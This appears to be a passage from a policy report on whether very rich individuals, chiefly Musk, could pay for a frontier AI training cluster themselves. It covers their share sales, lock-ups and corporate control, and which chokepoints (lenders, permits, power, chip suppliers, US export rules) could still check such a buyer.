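In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion, not much less than the price of a cluster. He planned to fund the purchase with $13 billion of loans that Twitter would repay, the $12.5 billion margin loan and $21 billion of his own money. According to Twitter's later lawsuit, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Took on a $12.5 Billion Personal Loan* (2022), the margin loan required $62.5 billion of Tesla shares as security, or about 62 million shares when he signed the deal. By early May Tesla's share price had fallen, and Mathews put the pledge at about 44% of Musk's Tesla holding.

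Musk also personally guaranteed the whole loan, so if the pledged shares did not cover it, the banks could pursue his other Tesla shares, his 46% of SpaceX and anything else he owned (Fortune, 2022).

Tesla's shares fell 12% on April 26, the day after the deal. SpotGamma's *Elon Musk's Margin Call?* (2022) linked the fall to fears about the loan. But the whole market was down that day, and Musk also began selling Tesla shares, though the public did not know this yet.

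Musk then replaced the margin loan in steps. In early May he halved it to $6.25 billion after other investors, including Oracle's founder Larry Ellison, promised about $7 billion. Tan (2022) reported in *Elon Musk seeks to scrap Tesla margin loan with new Twitter funding* that his advisers next sought up to $6 billion from buyers of preferred shares, which pay a fixed return. On May 25 he dropped the rest of the loan and raised the equity part of the deal to $33.5 billion, according to Fortune (2022).

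Musk probably dropped the margin loan from his Twitter financing mainly because Tesla's share price was falling. The stock had lost more than 30% since he signed the deal, according to the news report *Elon Musk will put up $6 billion to drop Tesla loans*. If the loan had already started, that drop would have used up most of the cushion before a margin call. Investors seemed relieved, and Tesla rose more than 6%, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk eliminates margin loan from Twitter deal funding, Tesla stock responds*.

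Dropping the loan turned out to be a good decision. Musk completed the purchase on October 27, when Tesla closed at about $225. If he had borrowed 20% of the value of his pledged shares that day, a fall to about $129 would have triggered a margin call. Tesla closed below that on December 22, eight weeks later. On the original $12.5 billion loan, he would have needed about $3.6 billion in cash to meet the call.

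#### What he sold

Musk raised most of his own part of the price by selling Tesla stock in four short periods. The share counts below are adjusted for the three-for-one split in August 2022.

| Dates in 2022 | Shares sold, million | Proceeds, $ billion | Average price, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 26–28 | 29 | 8.5 | 293 |
| August 5–9 | 24 | 6.9 | 290 |
| November 4–8 | 19.5 | 4.0 | 203 |
| December 12–14 | 22 | 3.6 | 163 |
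| Total | about 94 | about 23 | about 244 |

Elon Musk sold about 3% of Tesla in under eight months in 2022. In April he said he planned no further sales, and in August he said he was done selling. He sold more shares after both statements, so by November investors had little reason to believe him.

Musk was evidently short of cash at times. In October 2022 SpaceX lent him $1 billion, which he repaid the next month, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. He could not take such a loan from SpaceX today, because US law bars listed companies from making personal loans to their executives.

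Tesla's shares fell 63% between the day Musk agreed to buy Twitter and the end of 2022. Musk's selling can explain only part of that. Interest rates were rising, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost a third of its value that year, and investors worried about demand for Tesla's cars and about how much time Musk was spending at Twitter. If a founder sold shares to build an AI cluster, investors might similarly worry that she would spend less time on her company.

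Musk's 94 million shares would have brought in about $31 billion at the price on the day of the deal, but he got roughly 27% less. If the founder with $200 billion sold at the same discount, a year of selling 1% a quarter would leave her with about $45 billion after federal tax, and she would have to sell for about six more weeks to pay for her cluster.

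## Which individuals could pay for a cluster themselves?

Elon Musk could probably pay for a $50 billion cluster from his own fortune within a year, and there is a good chance Jeff Bezos could too. Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Michael Dell would each have to sell more than a quarter of what they own. Most other very rich people would need about two years. Founders who control a company's votes have an easier option, because they can direct much more money through the company than they could raise themselves.

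### The richest people in December 2026

The net worths in the table are Forbes's estimates for December 1, 2026, as listed in InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Bill Gates and Bernard Arnault are not in the top ten, so each has less than $150 billion.

| Person | Net worth, $ billion | Main holding (estimated value, $ billion) | Share of fortune to sell for $50 billion after tax | Own cash within 12 months, $ billion |
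|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 890 | SpaceX and Tesla | 7% | 46–64 |
| Jeff Bezos | 377 | Amazon (230) | 17% | 42–115 |
| Larry Page | 244 | Alphabet | 27% | 27–74 |
| Sergey Brin | 225 | Alphabet | 29% | 25–69 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 218 | Meta | 30% | 24–66 |
| Michael Dell | 194 | Dell Technologies (120) | 34% | 22–59 |
| Warren Buffett | 158 | Berkshire Hathaway | 42% | 18–48 |
| Steve Ballmer | 153 | Microsoft | 43% | 17–47 |
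| Rob Walton | 152 | Walmart | 43% | 17–46 |
| Larry Ellison | 150 | Oracle (125) | 44% | 17–46 |
| Jensen Huang | 133 | Nvidia (130) | 49% | 15–41 |

The figures in the last column are rough calculations, except for Musk, whose holdings are covered in more detail below. The low end assumes a person does what Musk did in 2022, when he sold about a fifth of his Tesla shares at 27% below their price on the day he agreed to buy Twitter. The high end assumes a person sells 40% of their fortune at an unchanged price, like the founder with $200 billion who sold 1% of her company each quarter. Both figures deduct federal tax but not state tax.

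These ranges are probably too high for some people. They are calculated as if the whole fortune were in listed shares and none of those shares already secured a loan. They also don't account for the rule on insider sales being more restrictive for people with very large stakes. Someone who owns 40% of a company and sells 1% of the company each quarter sells only a tenth of their holding in a year.

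Few of these people would need all the money within twelve months, because a builder pays for a cluster in stages. A $50 billion cluster built over two years costs $25 billion a year. Page and Brin could raise that even at the low end of their ranges, and Zuckerberg nearly could. Everyone else in the table could raise it somewhere within their range. Musk and probably Bezos could pay for a $100 billion campus built over two years, while Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Dell would have to sell near the top of their ranges two years in a row.

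These fortunes are unstable. Huang lost $44 billion in November, nearly the price of a cluster, when Nvidia's shares fell 25%. The leading billionaires together had lost $273 billion the month before, according to *Las 10 personas más ricas del mundo en noviembre de 2026* (Martignoni, 2026). *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) put Musk's fortune above $1 trillion in early October, and NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026), using Bloomberg's index, put it at just over $900 billion on December 3.

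Wealth taxes could also take some of the money. A billionaire tax proposed in California could have cost Brin $13 billion, a quarter of the price of a cluster, and by early October he had spent $102 million fighting it, according to Fortune.

### Bezos and Ellison

Monthly changes in a fortune give a rough idea of how much of it is in one company. Amazon's shares rose 7.56% in November, according to Noveliana (2026), in *10 Orang Terkaya di Dunia Desember 2026, Jensen Huang Terdepak*, and Bezos gained $16 billion. If nothing else he owns changed in value, his Amazon shares were worth:

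$16 billion / 0.0756 = $212 billion

After the rise they were worth about $228 billion, which leaves around $150 billion in other assets. By the same calculation, Ellison has about $125 billion in Oracle shares and only $25 billion in other assets. Huang has almost nothing outside Nvidia.

Bezos has regularly sold Amazon shares, so part of the $150 billion may be cash or investments he could sell quickly. Some of it is in private companies such as his rocket maker, Blue Origin, which would be much harder to sell. His range for the next twelve months would be $25–69 billion if we counted only his Amazon shares. He would therefore need some of his other assets, or a fairly stable share price, to pay for a cluster within a year.

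Ellison has relied more on borrowing against his shares. He can't freely sell pledged shares to pay for chips, because his lenders have first claim on the proceeds. If he could pledge his entire $125 billion Oracle stake on the terms banks offered Musk in 2022, he could borrow $25 billion, or half the price of a cluster, and anything he already owes would count toward that limit.

Oracle's shares fell 15% in November. On Musk's terms, a loan that started at 20% of the value of the shares would have risen to 23.5%, well below the 35% that triggers a margin call. The fall was about a third of the drop needed to trigger one. A billionaire who has already sold shares faces no risk of a margin call, but has paid tax on the sale and given up any later gains.

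### What Musk could sell before June 2027

Musk is worth more than twice as much as anyone else, but most of his fortune is in SpaceX shares that he can't sell yet. Two filings list his holdings: SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), for its stock-market listing, and an April 2026 filing about Tesla, cited in The People's Pharmacy's *How Much Tesla Does Elon Own* (2026).

| Holding | Shares, million | Value, $ billion | When he can sell |
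|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla shares | 413 | 165 | Now |
| Tesla options | 304 | 122, minus the cost of exercising them | After exercising them |
| SpaceX Class A shares | 849 | 115 | From mid-June 2027 |
| SpaceX Class B shares, already earned | 3,917 | 529 | From mid-June 2027 |
| SpaceX options | 350 | 47, minus the cost of exercising them | After exercising them, from mid-June 2027 |
| SpaceX Class B shares, not yet earned | 1,302 | – | Only after he meets targets for Mars or for data centers in space |

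The values assume $135 for a SpaceX share, the price in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and an estimated $400 for a Tesla share. The two companies are discussing a merger, and EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) puts their combined value at about $3.4 trillion. SpaceX accounts for $1.77 trillion of that at $135 a share, which leaves $1.63 trillion for Tesla's roughly 3.96 billion shares, or about $410 each. At these prices, Musk's holdings, including his options, would be worth somewhat more than Forbes's $890 billion, so one or both prices may be slightly too high.

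SpaceX's listing contract bars Musk from selling his shares through the 366th day after the date of the prospectus, in mid-June 2027. Until then he also can't pledge them for a new loan, use derivatives to pass on the risk, or publicly announce that he intends to. Some other large shareholders get early releases in 2027, but Musk does not, though Goldman Sachs could agree to release him. The SpaceX shares he had pledged before the listing were worth only about $32 million.

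For now, then, Musk would have to pay for a cluster with Tesla shares. One percent of Tesla is about 40 million shares, or $15.8 billion. If he sold that much each quarter for a year, he would have:

$63 billion × (1 − 0.238) = $48 billion

Musk would probably pay no state tax on the sale of his Tesla shares if he lives in Texas. If Tesla's share price fell as it did in 2022, he would get about $35 billion. The rule on insider sales might let him sell more, since an average week's trading in Tesla may well exceed 1% of its shares. A loan would add little, because Tesla caps his borrowing against his shares at $3.5 billion.

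By June, sales at this pace would have brought in about $24 billion after tax. That should be enough to start building, since the chips arrive late in construction.

Selling Tesla shares would also leave Musk with fewer votes to support the merger with SpaceX. According to EconoTimes, the merger needs the approval of holders of more than half of all Tesla shares, or about 1.98 billion votes. Musk's 413 million shares supply about a fifth of those. Chittum (2026) argues in *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk* that Tesla's shareholders are the main obstacle to a deal.

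A merger before mid-June could also leave Musk with almost nothing to sell. Tesla's investors would receive SpaceX shares instead of cash, and the lock-up covers shares he acquires later as well as those he already owns. Unless the contract made an exception, his $165 billion of Tesla shares would become SpaceX shares he couldn't sell. As of December 3, the companies had not agreed on terms.

### What he could sell afterwards

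From mid-June 2027, the same rule on insider sales would let Musk sell 1% of SpaceX's Class A shares, about 74 million, each quarter. At $135 a share, those sales would raise $10 billion a quarter before tax, or $30 billion a year after tax. If he also sold Tesla shares, he could raise about $79 billion in a full year. That would pay for one cluster, but he would have to spread the cost of a $100 billion campus over two years.

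The $46–64 billion range in the first table combines a year of Tesla share sales by Elon Musk with the two quarters of SpaceX share sales he could complete before December 2027.

Musk could sell faster through a registered offering. At the listing price, his 849 million Class A shares alone would sell for $115 billion, leaving him $87 billion after tax. SpaceX's record offering was for $75 billion, so he would probably have to split the shares into several sales. Other large shareholders will also be free to sell by around August 2027. They and Musk together own about 7.8 billion shares, and buyers may not want that many at close to the current price.

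Musk is the only person in the table who could pay $50 billion a year for a long time. At these prices, the Tesla and SpaceX shares he has already earned are worth about $809 billion and would cover 12 years. If the annual bill grew 2.3-fold each year, as the cost of the largest site recently has, they would last about three years.

#### Selling shares without losing SpaceX

Unlike most founders, Musk could sell shares in SpaceX with little risk of losing control of the company. Counting his options, he has 84.4% of the votes. Selling all his Class A shares, which carry one vote each, would reduce that to about 83%.

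Musk's ten-vote Class B shares in SpaceX turn into Class A when he sells them and, with some exceptions, when he pledges them, which makes borrowing against them less attractive. But even if he sold every Class B share he has earned, he could still vote the 1.3 billion he hasn't. Those would make up about three quarters of the remaining Class B shares, whose holders elect 51% of the board and decide whether to remove him as chief executive and chairman. He could therefore sell hundreds of billions of dollars of shares and still run SpaceX, as long as it kept employing him.

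### Votes are worth more than cash

SpaceX can pay for another cluster, so Musk doesn't have to sell anything to get one. The company sold $75 billion of new shares in its June listing, enough to pay for a cluster and cover its debts. The money came from outside investors, but Musk can now decide how the company spends it.

Paying through SpaceX would also cost Musk much less. He owns roughly 40% of the company, excluding his unearned shares. If SpaceX spent $50 billion on a cluster that turned out to be worthless, and its market value fell by the same amount, his stake would lose about $20 billion. To pay for the same cluster himself, he would have to sell $65.6 billion of shares.

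Zuckerberg has an even stronger reason to use his company's money. He could raise at most about $66 billion in a year by selling shares, while Meta generates about $135 billion a year in operating cash flow and already spends about that much on capital projects. He holds special shares with extra votes, so other shareholders can't replace the directors without his support. In October he told Meta's directors that he might leave California because of the proposed wealth tax, and Meta responded by creating a new class of stock, Fortune reported. If the new shares carry no votes, Meta could sell them to pay for data centers without weakening his control.

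Page and Brin also hold special voting shares in Alphabet. The company's operating cash flow is about $180 billion a year, more than the two could raise together even at the top of their ranges. To spend that money on a cluster, though, they would probably have to agree with each other and with the managers who run the company day to day.

Nvidia has only one class of common stock, so Huang has no extra votes. The company's free cash flow is about $140 billion a year, but he would have to persuade its board to pay for a cluster or sell about half of his assets to buy one himself.

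### Limits on a founder's control

A founder can tell his company to build a cluster for its business, but he can't simply take the cluster or the money for himself. Directors owe duties to the company, and SpaceX says its charter does not protect them from damages claims if they are disloyal, act in bad faith or obtain an improper benefit. SpaceX's audit committee reviews most deals worth more than $120,000 between it and its insiders, and a committee member with an interest in a deal can't vote on it.

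Insiders can still make very large deals with SpaceX. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm founded by SpaceX board member Antonio Gracias, owns some of the company's computing equipment. Three leases commit SpaceX's AI business to pay Valor about $20.2 billion in total, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. The arrangement suggests that a founder and a friendly director could agree on how to finance a cluster without much resistance from the board, though the deal itself may be perfectly reasonable.

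A founder who built a private cluster might normally face a claim for taking an opportunity that belonged to his company. SpaceX's charter waives many such claims, unless someone presents the opportunity to a director specifically in that role. Musk could therefore own a cluster himself while running SpaceX, with less legal risk than most chief executives would face.

Minority shareholders can sue, but SpaceX has made this difficult:

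- Only holders of at least 3% of its shares can bring a lawsuit on the company's behalf. At the listing price that takes $53 billion of stock, more than the price of a cluster, although shareholders can combine their holdings.
- Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A shareholder who sues over a business decision has to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.
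- Shareholders give up jury trials and can't bring class actions unless the company agrees.

SpaceX shareholders who want a vote on a proposal of their own must ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Musk has enough votes that they have to ask him, and he can vote the proposal down.

Tesla also has a 3% ownership threshold for derivative lawsuits, or about $48 billion of stock at $400 a share. In a 2025 letter posted on FinancialReports, a New York pension official urged shareholders to repeal it. A lawsuit over Musk's 2018 pay left his right to hundreds of millions of options uncertain for years, until the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in his favor. A shareholder who objected to a cluster might similarly delay part of the plan, but the company could finish building before a court decided.

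Tesla's investors have more power than SpaceX's because Musk doesn't hold a majority of Tesla's votes. They would lose most of that power in a merger that left SpaceX's share classes in place, and Musk would gain control of Tesla's cash. Some of the board members who negotiate for them have ties to Musk. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* that the chair of Tesla's pay committee sits on SpaceX's board, and that some of Musk's share awards would pay out quickly after a merger. Each company has set up a special committee to examine the deal, but Tesla's shareholders can still vote it down.

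## Who could still stop an actor that needs no investors?

A buyer with $50 billion of its own still needs a bank, permits, electricity and chips, and the provider of each can refuse. Chip supply is probably the strongest check, but neither chip sellers nor lenders usually ask whether a buyer will train its models safely.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the founder who spent a year selling shares now has $50 billion in Treasury bills at a broker. She wants a cluster of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks in Texas, with one gigawatt of server power.

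A founder who pays for a cluster herself still needs a broker to sell her Treasury bills and a bank to pay her suppliers. Both must obey court orders and sanctions, and US banks must report suspicious payments. But a transfer from a famous founder to Nvidia is unlikely to alarm anyone, and if one bank disliked the project, she could use another.

Next she needs permits and a power connection, and both depend heavily on location. New York has paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year, according to ProSight's *What Lenders Need to Underwrite in AI Data Centers*, and lawmakers in 14 states have pursued measures that could limit or delay construction. She can avoid New York, but large amounts of power are hard to find anywhere. Pilz and colleagues expected power to limit the growth of AI supercomputers up to 2030 more than chips or money would.

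Nvidia decides whether she gets chips, and when. At Bernstein's prices her racks would cost about $37 billion, a third of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the quarter to October. To fill the order quickly, Nvidia would have to keep Microsoft, Meta and others waiting, and it has little reason to do that for a new customer. TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia and would not deal with her. The export-licensing office could not block the sale, because a sale to an American for use in Texas is not an export.

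The last step is insurance. A lender would require it, but an owner with no lender can go without it and bear the risk of fires and storms.

| Who can refuse | Usual reasons | Without a lender or investor |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian or broker | Court order, sanctions, suspected fraud | Remains |
| Paying bank | Sanctions, suspected money laundering | Remains |
| Local permitting authority | Zoning, noise, water, air pollution | Remains, but no lender checks the permits too |
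| Power supplier | Too little capacity, doubts about payment | Remains, though cash removes most doubts about payment |
| Chip seller | Other customers come first, export law | Remains |
| Chip manufacturer | Full factories, export law | Remains |
| Export-licensing office | Destination, nationality of the users | Remains, for sites abroad or foreign users |
| Insurer | Risk of fire, flood or theft | Mostly disappears |

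Some self-funders can skip other steps. Nvidia does not need a chip seller's approval, though it still depends on TSMC and the memory makers. The Chinese government controls the country's large banks, permits and power grid, so its main obstacle is the supply of good chips.

A self-funder also has no lender double-checking other parties' work. Lenders commonly want to see permits before they pay, while an owner with cash can start building and argue about permits later. But outside capital does not reliably prevent this. xAI had raised billions of dollars from investors when it ran gas turbines at Colossus 1 without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines did not need them.

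Most of these refusals work only before the cluster opens. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while that can still change the outcome. By this standard, Nvidia has only partial control. It can refuse to deliver the racks, but once they are running it cannot easily see what the founder trains or take the racks back. Her power supplier could still disconnect her, unless she had built her own power plant. Failing that, stopping her would take a court or a government.

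### What lenders check

Lenders mostly want to know whether the developer will finish the site and whether a reliable tenant will pay for it. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* lists what they examine during construction, including the main tenant's credit, the expected rent, the developer's experience and access to power.

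*Infrastructure Insights* (2026), a guide from the Loan Market Association, a trade body, describes how lenders protect themselves. They may require the developer to guarantee completion, or a contractor to promise a fixed price and date, and they often pay out the loan as the project reaches milestones. They usually take the site, the customer contracts and, where the law allows, the permits as security. The guide also lists insurance, cooling, energy efficiency and water use among the things lenders look at, but not AI safety.

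But lenders are more cautious about sites built only for training than about sites that run finished models for users. LMA explains that long-term demand for training sites is less certain and that they may be hard to convert to other uses. Reliance on outside capital may therefore already slow construction of training clusters a little, for reasons unrelated to what the models can do.

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a loan of up to $3.1 billion, shows what this looks like in a contract. Before signing, the lenders had to receive:

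- proof of the borrower's identity and owners, under laws against money laundering and corruption
- the customer contracts and data-center leases, with no defaults under either
- a financial model of the project
- confirmation that nothing had seriously damaged the business since the end of 2024

The borrower also promises not to use the money for business that violates sanctions, and confirms that it has the required insurance and environmental permits. None of the ten conditions for signing sets a safety standard for the models that customers train.

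The law firm Goulston & Storrs suggests in *Lenders Beware* (National Law Review, 2026) that lenders consider requiring borrowers that depend on AI to maintain reasonable AI governance and risk controls. Lenders could also ask a borrower to report serious model failures and to confirm that it knows of no misuse of its models. The firm doesn't expect such terms to become standard soon, and they would mainly be meant to protect repayment. They would suit an AI developer better than a company that only rents out chips.

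A loan could reinforce public safety rules even if the lender didn't care about safety. Loan contracts commonly require the borrower to obey the law. If a government made safety tests compulsory, a developer that skipped them might face action from its lenders as well as from the regulator.

A rich guarantor can make lenders much less demanding about the project itself. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that a guarantee from Meta led lenders to bid against each other to finance its Louisiana site. Three months later, Bloomberg's *AI Data Center Boom Sparks Fears of Glut Amid Lending Frenzy* (2025) described a borrower who wanted a loan for 150% of a data center's construction cost. Lenders have become more careful since then, but they may become less careful again when share prices recover, however dangerous the models are by then.

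### Is money or hardware the better lever?

The case for using capital to govern AI rests on how few actors can pay for a frontier cluster without outside capital. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all depend on it, so if their lenders and shareholders demanded safety audits, three of the most important developers would have to respond.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurance, audits, procurement rules and investors' checks can reduce risk while helping the industry grow. A company that fails an audit might pay more for capital or be unable to raise it, so these measures have built-in enforcement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) points out that financiers' decisions also affect where AI infrastructure goes, who controls it and who bears the risk.

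*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers have considerable potential to act as regulators of frontier AI. But a company rich enough to fund its own cluster can often pay for its own losses too. Insurers would have little influence over it unless the law required it to buy insurance, as US law does for the operators of nuclear power plants.

The main objection to relying on lenders and investors to restrain AI developers is that some of the most powerful actors don't need their money. Microsoft, Apple and the US and Chinese governments could all build a cluster without a lender's approval. If banks imposed strict safety terms, the terms would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, which could pay for a cluster from its own cash flow. Frontier development might then move to the companies with the most money.

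Investors may also push a company to move faster instead of restraining it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that investors can price risk but argue that they more often reward speed. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors who have financed spending on that scale need the company to keep growing, so they are unlikely to be the first to ask it to slow down.

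Lenders are also easy to replace. In IFR's *PFI Data Centre Roundtables 2025* (2025), a discussion among financiers, Joseph Luca said that "capital availability is not necessarily an issue" and that finding the right projects was harder. A bank that demanded safety tests could lose the deal to one that didn't, unless most large lenders acted together or a regulator required them to.

#### The argument for controlling chips

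Replacing Nvidia or TSMC is much harder. The standard argument for using chips to govern AI comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They give four reasons why computing hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms:

- Large clusters are easy to detect because they need so much space, power and cooling.
- The owner of a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm.
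- Officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- Only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making them.

Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with nuclear technology. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 each.

An actor that needs no investors still faces the chip shortage. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. Clusters have also become easier to spot because they use more power. The AI supercomputer that Sastry and colleagues gave as an example used about 25 megawatts, and Colossus 2 now has roughly 50 times as much server power.

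They also describe weaknesses. An owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. Finding one does not reveal what models it runs, and developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites. Licensing large amounts of computing could also protect the companies that already have the chips.

On balance, chip restrictions look more effective against self-funders than financial ones, because a buyer that needs no outside capital still depends on chip manufacturers. But someone has to make access to chips depend on safety. Belfield proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight of frontier training. US export rules, by contrast, depend mostly on where the chips are going and who will use them.

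### The current US export rules

On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced its broadest new chip controls in some time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, which US export law did not previously prevent. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau said that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network.

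A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, and added up over all the chips. For Nvidia's H100, the threshold works out at:

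12,000,000 / (989 × 16) = about 760 chips

That is less than a thousandth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The rule also counts linked data centers as one if they work as a single system, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting a few hundred chips at each of many connected sites. Data centers that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

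The rule also covers chips made outside the United States. Manufacturers must check their customers more carefully, and some chip designers have fewer ways to show that a powerful chip is not meant for data centers. Exporters and data-center operators must investigate direct and indirect owners, so a foreign buyer that avoids investors may still have to answer questions about who owns it.

Whether a buyer needs a US license also depends on where the chips are going. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require one, unless the buyer is a US company or owned by one, and the exporter reports the sale. Singapore's state funds could easily pay for a cluster, but a US official can now stop them from filling one in Singapore with Nvidia chips by refusing a license. Exports to the Gulf states already required a license. Exports to Norway and Japan don't,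 unless the chips would serve companies from China or another embargoed country.

The rule is a serious obstacle for Alibaba but does not hinder American companies that build at home, such as Microsoft in Wisconsin, even though either company could train a dangerous model.

The rules may also change while a cluster is under construction. The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) in January, and its November rule formally withdrew a 2025 worldwide licensing system that it had never enforced. A foreign buyer could finish the buildings under one policy and find that another applies when it needs the chips.

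### Who would build beyond the regulators' reach?

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that strict regulation could push frontier development into countries with weaker rules, and suggests linking export controls to governance to prevent this. Most self-funders have little reason to move for now, because the United States puts few limits on what private owners may train.

The large cloud companies might go abroad for power or faster permits, but they would gain little by leaving to escape safety rules, because their customers, staff and most valuable assets would stay behind. The EU's AI Act also applies to models offered in Europe, wherever the developer trained them. Governments have even less reason to leave, since they can change the rules at home or exempt themselves.

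Chinese companies have the clearest motive for evasion because they want access to better chips. The November rule makes evasion riskier. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate it, and may cut off companies that take part. A small country might decide that one cluster is not worth losing part of its trade with the United States.

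A billionaire who opposed new limits on training at home might be more tempted to build abroad. Paraguay, for example, has large hydroelectric dams and is not on the list of countries that need a US license to receive advanced chips. If she built there for her own use, she could probably export the racks legally today, but the Commerce Department could add Paraguay to the list before all of them arrived. The finished cluster would be a $50 billion asset that she could not move, in a country that could tax it, cut its power or seize it.

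A cluster on a ship would be easier to move than one on land but much harder to supply. A one-gigawatt cluster and its cooling need about three times the output of the largest floating power plants, along with regular fuel deliveries. The ship would also be subject to the law of the country whose flag it flew. If its owner didn't register it anywhere, it would lose much of its legal protection against being boarded.

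A company that put its cluster in orbit would still be subject to government control. US export rules do not treat a launch into space as an export, but SpaceX needs government licenses for its rockets and radio links, including for the data-center satellites it has proposed. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must supervise what their companies do in space.

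The founder would have a lot to lose at home wherever she built. After raising $50 billion, she would still own about $134 billion of shares, probably through an American broker. A US court could freeze them, much as Western governments froze Russia's reserves. Deliberately breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Musk would also risk SpaceX's government contracts and launch licenses, which are worth far more to him than a cluster.
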